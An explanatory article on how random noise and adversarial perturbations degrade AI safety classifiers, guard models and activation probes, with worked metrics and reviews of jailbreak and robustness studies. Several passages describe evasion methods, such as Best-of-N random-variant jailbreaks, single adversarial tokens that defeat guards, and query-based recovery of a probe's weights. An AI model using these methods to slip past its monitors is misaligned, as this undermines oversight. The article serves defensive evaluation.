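# How noise and adversarial perturbation affect the reliability of safety classifiers

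## What safety classifiers do and how their reliability is measured

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content as harmful or harmless and triggers an action, such as blocking a message or alerting a reviewer, when the score passes a threshold. The content may be a request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, an uploaded picture, or a language model's internal state as it generates text. Chat applications commonly run such classifiers as live safeguards, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025).

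Classifiers in use receive messier inputs than those in their training data. People misspell words, phones compress photographs, and some users deliberately alter text or images to get harmful material through. Random noise is a change drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the classifier. In an adversarial perturbation, someone chooses the change, within a set size limit, to degrade the classifier's performance as much as possible. Engineers sometimes add noise as a defence, to make the classifier's verdict harder to change.

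In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

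### Score, threshold and the main forms

A classifier computes a score s(x) for an input x and flags the input if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Training shapes s, and the operator chooses τ. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful material but also more harmless material. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers screened the inputs and outputs of its chatbot Claude. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) while false alarms stayed under fixed limits.

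The most common safety classifier for text is the guard model, a stand-alone classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard established the usual design, in which a language model reads a prompt, optionally with its answer, and a list of hazard categories, then writes a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard follow the same design, and current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). A written verdict has no visible threshold, but an operator can recover a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts. Iris Content Guard, a larger and newer model, instead outputs fourteen scores between 0 and 1, one per harm category, and by default flags an input when any score reaches 0.5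 (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026).

Some classifiers, such as the one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), see only the prompt and judge it before the main model starts to respond. This is early enough to prevent any harm, but much of the evidence may be in the response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the best classifier at judging whole exchanges was a fine-tuned Llama Guard. Almost all of its advantage came from seeing the response, although the experiment included no classifier trained on prompts alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that judges each response in the context of its prompt. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one.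 The new rate is about half the old one, though two events are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

Image moderation works the same way. A network maps a grid of pixel values to scores for categories such as nudity or graphic violence, and the platform hides images that score too high. The mathematics of perturbation is simplest for images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes only in whole characters or words.

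A fourth form, the activation probe, takes the language model's internal values, called activations, as its input. The model computes a long vector of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe takes that vector h and returns σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The language model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise one token with an unusually high activation could cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

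Probes, which take little compute, have outperformed classifiers that read text in some recent tests, although they once had a reputation as inferior. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe of about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running memory of the conversation. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded agent sessions, while a monitor that used the full language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. The probe in Mohammad and Bayazıt's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses 262 kilobytes of stored directions, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for a guard model of 7 billion parameters. It beat four guard models on a set of jailbreak prompts, but the best guard model did much better than the probe on OpenAI's moderation set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports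 that probes complement classifiers that read text, and that both still struggle when inputs differ from the training data.

Developers often use these forms together. Anthropic's newer system runs a linear probe over all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a guard model.

### Refusal as an embedded classifier

A language model trained for safety also sorts requests into harmful and harmless when it refuses some and answers others. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that safety training embeds a classifier in the model. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, so if the first generated token determines whether the model refuses, the prompt can be classified by checking whether that token starts one of those phrases. On this view, a successful jailbreak is a false negative, and a refusal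 of a harmless question is a false positive.

The team looked for the embedded classifier by cutting a model off after its first few layers, attaching a small classification head and training it to predict the full model's refusals. The best truncated models reached an F1 score (a measure of agreement, defined below) above 80% with as little as 20% of the architecture. Across the five models tested, safe and unsafe prompts were most clearly separated before the final layer.

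Unlike other classifiers, refusal has no adjustable threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore treat it as a single fixed operating point and compare it with probes set to raise the same number of false alarms. Across fifteen models and a set of reworded prompts, a probe reading the last position before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusal caught 32%. The probe's real advantage is smaller than this gap, because the probe largely tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and some of its extra catches were refusals in unusual wording that the researchers' phrase-matching had counted as compliance.

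Some evidence also suggests that models recognize harm and refuse it in separate steps. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, probed models whose refusal mechanism others had removed and found that harmful prompts were as easy to detect as before. A probe might therefore catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse, but Llorente-Saguer tested only clean, single-turn English prompts, which an attacker would not send.

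### Measuring reliability

At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful, and it depends on how common harm is. If a fraction π of all inputs is harmful, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

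Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier has a TPR of 78.6% and an FPR of 5%. It flags about 79 of the 100 harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about one in seven flagged requests is harmful. Because this share, called precision, depends on the harm rate, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, reports it separately for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

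Live systems need much stricter limits than 5%. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Alfano and colleagues applied their 5% limit to benign sessions chosen to be difficult, so it is not directly comparable to these rates.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures performance at a single threshold, so models with similar F1 scores can perform very differently at other thresholds. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard model with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on harmful requests and found nearly equal F1 scores, 88.8% for the guard and 88.5% for DeepSeek. When each model was limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, the guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's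 scores were clustered near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging safe requests also caused it to miss many harmful ones. The benchmark is the developers' own and follows the policy their guard was trained on, which favours the guard, but the gap is still hard to dismiss given the similar F1 scores.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold τ varies, so it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The part of the curve below an FPR of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that catches no harmful inputs at those FPRs can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

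For example, suppose a detector scores 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 980 score 0.1, and the other 20, which are innocent questions about poisons and weapons, score 0.95. Of the harmful prompts, 30 are blatant and score 0.99, while the other 70 score 0.6. The blatant prompts outrank every harmless prompt and the other harmful ones outrank 98% of them, so the AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.986. If the FPR is capped at 1%, or ten harmless prompts, τ must be above 0.95, because any lower threshold flags all 20 innocent questions about poisons and weapons. The detector then catches only 30 of the 100 harmful prompts. If the cap is 2%, it can catch all of them.

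Real classifiers show the same pattern. Llorente-Saguer ran four on one set of prompts:

| Classifier | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard (activation probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise reports TPR at fixed FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic.

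Even at a strict threshold, a classifier's detection rate depends on the test set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Llama Guard models passed 97–99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones, far below the 93.2% in the table. Llorente-Saguer used plainly worded harmful requests, while about three quarters of Young's harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks. Part of the difference may also come from the set-up, because Young supplied his own system prompts and parsed the verdicts by rule.

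A classifier is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the inputs that score near 0.8 are harmful. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) measures the quality of the probabilities separately from ranking, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then misses nearly every harmful input. Noise that lowers all scores can likewise preserve the ranking while causing a fixed threshold to miss more harmful inputs.

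Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which harmful content gets through. Usually a judge decides which attempts count, and the judge is itself a classifier that makes errors. The rate also depends on how long the attacker may keep trying. Alfano and colleagues ran an automated attacker against Beam, a large language model, with 100 harmful objectives. The attacker achieved half of them within 30 queries each and 84% within 256. In a separate test, they replayed recorded attacks and estimated that their probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Attackers can't respond to the probe in a replay, so the estimate doesn't show how well the probe would work against an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence it faces.

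### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of s, which shows how the score responds to a small change in any part of the input. Anyone can do this with an open-weight guard such as Llama Guard or Iris Content Guard. An attacker who sees only scores can submit inputs, read s(x), and work out which changes look promising by comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs. An attacker who sees only decisions learns whether s(x) reached τ, but not how close a failed attempt came.

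Noirot Ferrand and colleagues call any attacker who sees only outputs black-box, but an attacker learns far more per query from a service that publishes its scores than from one that only blocks. They also found that attacks built on an extracted part of a model often work on the full model. Keeping scores secret may therefore help less when a close copy of the classifier is available.

### Four uses of noise

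Noise enters the design and testing of classifiers in four ways. Here ε denotes a random change, which for text means random edits to characters or words.

- Noise in training: the developer perturbs the training examples at random and fits the classifier to the results. In use, it runs once on the unaltered input.
- One noisy pass at test time: the system draws a single ε and decides by whether s(x + ε) ≥ τ. The same input can get different verdicts on different tries.
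- A vote over many noisy copies: the system classifies x + ε₁, …, x + εₙ and returns the majority label, at the cost of n evaluations.
- Noise as a probe: the system measures how far the score moves when noise hits the input, and treats unusual movement as a sign of tampering. (This is a test of stability and has nothing to do with activation probes.)

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another, even when they look alike. Suppose a classifier flags a certain harmful prompt on 90% of noisy passes, each pass independent of the others. If the classifier makes one pass per submission, an attacker who submits the prompt 20 times gets it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it instead takes a majority vote over 101 noisy copies of each submission, the 20 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

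## Random noise and worst-case perturbation

A random change and a worst-case change can have the same size and affect a classifier very differently. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give the usual definitions for images. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, y the correct label, and r the perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed. Then

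risk = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

worst-case risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of 1{h(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over inputs, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change δ, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk counts an input as an error if even one change within the budget makes the classifier wrong. Replacing the maximum with an average over random changes gives the risk under noise. An average can't exceed a maximum, so noise that stays within the budget never does more damage than the worst case. It usually does far less, mainly because the inputs have many dimensions.

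Both definitions keep y fixed, which assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label. This assumption is reasonable for faint noise in an image but often false for text.

### The √d gap

Some classifiers, such as simple activation probes, compute a linear raw score s(x) = w·x + b. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Among all changes of length r, the one that points directly opposite to w lowers the score most, by r‖w‖. An attacker who knows w can therefore push a flagged input below the threshold τ with a change barely longer than the input's margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary, (s(x) − τ)/‖w‖.

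Random noise of length r is a vector δ that is equally likely to point in any direction. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along w, the score changes by ‖w‖δ₁, where δ₁ is the first coordinate of δ. The squares of the d coordinates add up to r², and by symmetry each square averages r²/d. The typical size of δ₁ is therefore r/√d, so the score typically moves by r‖w‖/√d and is equally likely to rise or fall.

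The worst-case change is √d times as effective as a typical random change of the same length, where d is the number of dimensions. Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so the ratio is 64. A walk of 4,096 equal steps shows the same effect. Someone who always steps forward ends up 4,096 steps from the start, while someone who tosses a coin to choose between forward and backward at each step typically ends up about 64 steps away, because most of the steps cancel.

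Suppose an input has a margin of 1. A well-aimed change slightly longer than 1 gets it past the classifier. A random change of length 20 typically moves it only about 20/64 = 0.31 towards or away from the boundary, so it crosses only if the movement towards the boundary is at least 3.2 times its typical size. That happens about 7 times in 10,000, so a developer who tested the classifier with random noise of this length would see almost no failures.

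Real classifiers are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the distance to the boundary in a random direction is still about √d times the shortest distance, up to constants, if the boundary is flat enough near the input. This condition is strict, since the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling under other noise distributions for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. These results are consistent with *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), which reports that a neural network's boundary looks far from a typical input in most random two-dimensional slices, and that most networks in use fail only under noise of very large variance.

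Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change, but only within m randomly chosen directions. If the input has d dimensions, the shortest successful change is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without this restriction. With d = 4,096 and m = 41, an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long. On four image networks, with m as low as 1% of d, the measured distances averaged within 10% of this formula. The team also hid faint copies of a few words in a photograph, at random positions and in random sizes. They searched only over how strongly each copy showed, and the network mislabelled the photograph although it looked unchanged.

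### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry works in reverse, so an error rate measured under noise gives an estimate of how near the boundary is. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For a linear score, the noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the clean input's distance from the boundary is

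distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and is negative for μ below one half. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√d, or 64σ when d = 4,096.

| Error rate in noise (μ) | Distance to a flat boundary | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 50 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 28 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 21 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75σ | 13 |

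The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting errors from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles it. A clean test result is also weaker than it looks. If a classifier labels 1,000 noisy copies correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that μ is below about 0.3%, which puts a flat boundary at least 2.75σ away, still a small fraction of the noise length. (Randomized smoothing builds its guaranteed radius from the same formula.)

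Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the formula on image networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each image, they estimated the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because networks with these error rates in noise should have errors at about that distance from the original image.

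One of their examples shows how the estimate can mislead. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph "miniature poodle". The noise had σ = 0.08 and a typical length of 31.4. The formula estimates the distance to that class's boundary as 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found one at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to handle boundaries of any shape. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, again below one half, be the share of noisy copies that fall in E. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). It equals that value when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate.

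The theorem applies only to noisy copies, though, and the clean input can be much further from any error. Suppose d = 4,096 and the classifier is right everywhere within 65.6σ of the clean input x and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies are then errors, and half of all copies lie within about 1.6σ of an error, as the theorem requires, but x is 65.6σ from the nearest one. Nobody expects a real classifier to look like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, so Ford and colleagues' argument about clean images depends on their measurements.

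A low error rate in noise also doesn't prove that x is safe, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on the distance from x to the nearest error. A thin spike of errors could reach almost to x and take up so little of the surrounding space that no realistic number of random samples would hit it.

Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the usual pattern. A network trained on worst-case changes to handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but labelled only 78.2% of images correctly under strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat. Because of such exceptions, a developer who needs robustness to both kinds of change has to measure each separately, even though one is usually some evidence of the other.

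### Distance in text

Even for images, the length of a perturbation is only a substitute for what people care about. Pinot and colleagues use it in place of "too small for a human to notice", which they describe as hard to formalize. Length also fails to capture many changes that occur in practice, such as rain, fog or an altered object in the scene, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation.

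There is no good measure of how much a perturbation changes a text's meaning. Edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, can be small when the meaning changes and large when it doesn't. Replacing one letter turns "it is not safe to mix these cleaners" into "it is now safe to mix these cleaners", which changes a warning into dangerous advice. Translating a request into French changes nearly every character but leaves the request the same. A safety classifier should distinguish the warning from the dangerous advice and treat the request the same in both languages. Counting changed words has the same problem as edit distance. Another option is to measure the distance between embeddings, vectors that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning, but this distance inherits the model's errors, and an attacker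 can look for those too.

The definitions still work if a list of permitted texts replaces the ball of radius r. The worst case is the permitted text that the classifier handles worst, and noise is a random draw from the list. For very small budgets, testers can check the whole list. If there are 95 possible characters, a 200-character prompt has 18,800 variants with one character replaced and about 176 million with two replaced. For larger budgets, testers have to sample or search, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

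In text, the advantage of choosing which word to change over changing one at random depends on where the classifier finds its evidence. If the verdict on a 40-word prompt depends on one word, a random one-word change hits that word one time in 40, while an attacker who knows the classifier changes it every time. If several words are each enough to trigger a flag, no single-word change will prevent it. The √d argument doesn't apply to text, because text has no directions in which small changes could add up or cancel.

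An activation probe takes a vector as input, so the geometry applies to the probe itself. But an attacker who can only type text cannot choose that vector freely, and a perturbation that defeats the probe in theory may not correspond to any text. Editing text also doesn't produce small, evenly spread changes in the vector, because one altered letter can split a word into different tokens and shift the activations at every later position. Gaussian noise in the activations and random typos in the prompt are therefore different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

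An edit can also change the correct label, so a changed verdict is not always a mistake. A classifier that passes the warning about cleaners and flags the altered version is working properly. Testers who apply random edits and count every changed verdict as an error will understate the classifier's reliability, especially when the edits are large.

### Typos, paraphrases and model updates

Accidental typos are random noise. Their distribution is far from uniform, since people tend to hit neighbouring keys or drop doubled letters, but it doesn't depend on the classifier. The same misspelling is an adversarial perturbation if someone chose it because the classifier had missed it before, so you can't tell from the text alone which it is. A detection rate measured on ordinary typos therefore predicts how the classifier will do with careless users, but not with people trying to evade it.

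Paraphrases change too many characters to fit within a small edit limit, so tests with such limits exclude them. Random noise and worst-case perturbation can both still be defined for paraphrases if the permitted changes are any text with the same meaning. Ordinary users who word a request in different ways provide random samples of these texts, while an attacker searches for the wording that the classifier misses. But nobody can list all the texts with a given meaning, and deciding whether two texts mean the same thing takes judgement. It is therefore hard to measure, let alone guarantee, robustness to semantic attacks, which are fluent prompts whose harmful intent lies in their meaning rather than in odd characters.

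When a developer retrains a language model, its activations shift, and a probe trained on the old ones may misread the new ones. Nobody chose this shift to defeat the probe, so it isn't adversarial. But much of it may be common to all inputs, so it doesn't average out as random noise does. If every activation vector moves by the same vector v, the scores of a linear probe with weights w all move by w·v. The AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold now flags too many inputs or too few. Rerunning the probe or taking a vote over noisy copies doesn't help, because every copy carries the same shift. The damage depends on how closely v aligns with w. If v pointed in a random direction, the damage would be small by the √d argument, but retraining that alters how the model represents harmful content could well move activations along w.

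In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated embedding drift for a linear classifier of toxic comments, using independent Gaussian noise, a push in one fixed direction, and a rotation. They report that all three reduced the AUROC to about chance, and they describe noise of σ = 0.02 as a drift of roughly one degree. But σ applies to each coordinate, so in 896 dimensions the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. The embedding itself has length 1, which makes the angle about 31 degrees, and a collapse under such a large change is much less surprising. A push shared by all embeddings should leave a linear classifier's ranking almost intact, so something else in the set-up probably contributed to the fixed-direction result. The team measured no real updates and lists the size of real drift as an open question. The experiment therefore doesn't show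 that small updates break probes, though retesting a probe after every update is still sensible.

### Many random tries

Random noise becomes a search when someone keeps drawing new noise until a draw succeeds. Each draw is made without regard to the classifier, but the classifier's response determines which one is kept. As with the repeated noisy passes described earlier, the probability that at least one of k independent draws succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability for a single draw. If p = 1%, the probability is 63% after 100 draws and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

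Random search is much weaker than a worst-case perturbation. For a linear score in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 10,000 random changes typically moves the score 3.85 times as far as a single random change usually does, which is only 6% of what a worst-case change of the same length achieves. The search still succeeds if that 6% is enough to cross the decision boundary. A 1% error rate under random noise may therefore be tolerable when the noise comes from typos, but an attacker who keeps trying is nearly certain to succeed.

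An attacker who sees scores can do much better than trying random perturbations. If the score is linear in inputs that the attacker controls directly, the attacker can recover the full weight vector w by querying x once, then querying it again with a small change to each coordinate in turn. With 4,096 coordinates, this takes 4,097 queries, after which the attacker can compute the worst-case perturbation exactly.

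Trying many random variants of a prompt has worked well against language models' own refusals. In Hughes, Price and colleagues' *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), a single unaltered attempt succeeded for 0.6% of harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while at least one of 10,000 random variants succeeded for 78%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested random changes to letters and capitals on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Within 1,000 tries, between 88% and 98% of requests succeeded, depending on the model and the judge. Some of this success comes from randomness in the models' answers, since repeating an unchanged prompt can also eventually succeed. A guard model that always gives the same verdict on the same text doesn't have this randomness, so the attacker has to rely on changes to the text.

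Success rates differ greatly between requests, and this determines how the overall rate grows with more tries. For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests improves more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to a group of requests with very low success rates per try. After 1,000 tries, a request with a 1% success rate has almost certainly succeeded, while one with a 0.01% rate still has a 90% chance of having failed every time, so the remaining failures are mostly resistant requests. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, leaving no resistant group.

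Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecast. If A(n) is the attack success rate after n tries per request, then for larger N

1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α,

where α describes how the requests' success probabilities are spread near zero. A smaller α means more resistant requests and slower growth. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the previously unsuccessful requests still unsuccessful. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12 points on average. It goes wrong because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. For GPT-4.1-mini under one judge, it predicted 77% when the true figure was 93%.

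A test that allows only one try per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse on the first try than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but did better by the fifteenth.

More tries don't always help much. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that cut the success rate at 7,200 random tries from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B. Under another defence it compared, the rate rose only from 17.3% at 1,200 tries to 22.0% at 7,200. When the rate levels off like this, most of the remaining requests probably have a success probability so close to zero that more random changes of the same kind are nearly useless, and an attacker would have to change the method. Operators can also limit k directly, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated flags.

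Ordinary use can also produce many tries without an attacker. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), risks grow with the scale of deployment because a behaviour too rare to appear in a small evaluation can still appear among the far larger number of queries a deployed model receives. If a classifier misses one harmful request in 10,000 because of ordinary variation in wording, a test with 1,000 such requests will probably show no misses, but a service that receives a million harmful requests should expect about 100 misses.

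## How perturbation degrades safety classifiers

Perturbations can enter a safety system at several points. Users and attackers can change the input text or image. Retraining a language model shifts the embeddings that a classifier takes from it, and anyone who runs the model can add noise to its activations. Some guards for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) use a list of extracted features, which can also contain errors. Researchers have measured the damage at each of these points, but their results are hard to compare because they used very different perturbation sizes, and some changes described as small are very large.

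### Changes to the text

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guard models on altered prompts. Some prompts contained typos, disguised keywords, ciphers or veiled expressions. Others exploited the guard's abilities as a language model, such as following instructions or playing a role, or added tokens intended to make it misbehave. Simple alterations got past most of the guards, and a single adversarial token caused them to fail 44.5% of the time on average.

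Inserting one token changes very little of the text, so a well-chosen edit can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. To measure how much the choice of token matters, a tester would also have to insert random tokens into the same prompts. The average does not show how much the guards differ. It could come from fifteen guards that each fail on nearly half the attempts, or from seven that nearly always fail and eight that rarely do. An operator who runs only one guard needs to know which case applies.

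The simpler alterations also include both accidental errors, such as typos, and deliberate evasion, such as ciphers. A failure rate that pools the two does not measure how often a classifier fails on ordinary traffic or against a determined attacker.

Young compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones, most of which present a request as ordinary business or research. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. This gap measures how well a guard copes with semantic attacks unlike those in the public collections. It doesn't measure the effect of a perturbation within some budget, because the new prompts are not edited copies of the public ones.

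The gaps in accuracy are misleading, though, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set.

Young also gives each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so we can estimate detection rates for each set. The estimates below assume that a guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If it did worse, its true detection rate on the new prompts is higher than estimated, by at most about 7 percentage points.

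| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (est.) | Harmful prompts caught, new (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

The drop in accuracy reflects worse detection for Qwen3Guard, which loses about two thirds of its detections, and for WildGuard, which loses more than half. Llama Guard 3 catches about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts in the two sets.

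Young wrote the new prompts himself and estimates the margin of error for that set at about 8 points. Some of the labels are debatable. One of his examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and allowing it may well be correct. He suggests that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but adds that the data can't distinguish this from a difference in style between the public and new prompts.

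Some classifiers failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. Granite Guardian 3.2 did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so presumably produced no readable verdict. If so, an operator using this classifier could stop about 87% of harmful prompts by blocking everything without a clear verdict, but the share of harmless prompts blocked would rise from 26% to about 34%.

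Young also varied the operator's instructions telling a guard how to classify. Across seven templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five guards across templates but lost the most accuracy on new prompts, which gives little support to Young's suggestion that such stability may indicate how well a guard will handle new prompts. Training can make a guard less sensitive to wording, but a guard that is robust to one kind of change may still make errors under another.

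### Drift in the embeddings

Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift in the embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They computed the embeddings with a small Qwen language model, trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) on most of them, and kept the classifier fixed. They then altered the stored embeddings of the test comments and rescaled each to length 1, without changing the comments or the language model. At a drift of about σ = 0.02, the classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

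This noise has a length of about 0.6 across all 896 coordinates. By the √d argument, it affects a linear classifier about as strongly as a worst-case change of length 0.02. Whether that breaks the classifier depends on the margins.

Sahoo and colleagues' own estimate suggests that the noise isn't enough to reduce the classifier to chance. They assume a typical raw score of 1 and a weight vector of length √896, or about 30. The noise then changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. It reverses a verdict only if it moves the score by more than 1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 5% of the time. They express the same numbers as a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8 and state that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3, but a classifier that gets an extra 5% of its verdicts wrong is still far better than chance.

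The three kinds of drift tested also differ greatly in size at the same σ. At σ = 0.02, the Gaussian noise turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, the rotation by about 2 degrees and the push in a fixed direction by about 1 degree. Yet at the largest σ, the three AUROCs were all close to chance and differed by at most about 6 percentage points. This similarity is further evidence that a problem in the shared set-up, rather than drift, caused the collapse.

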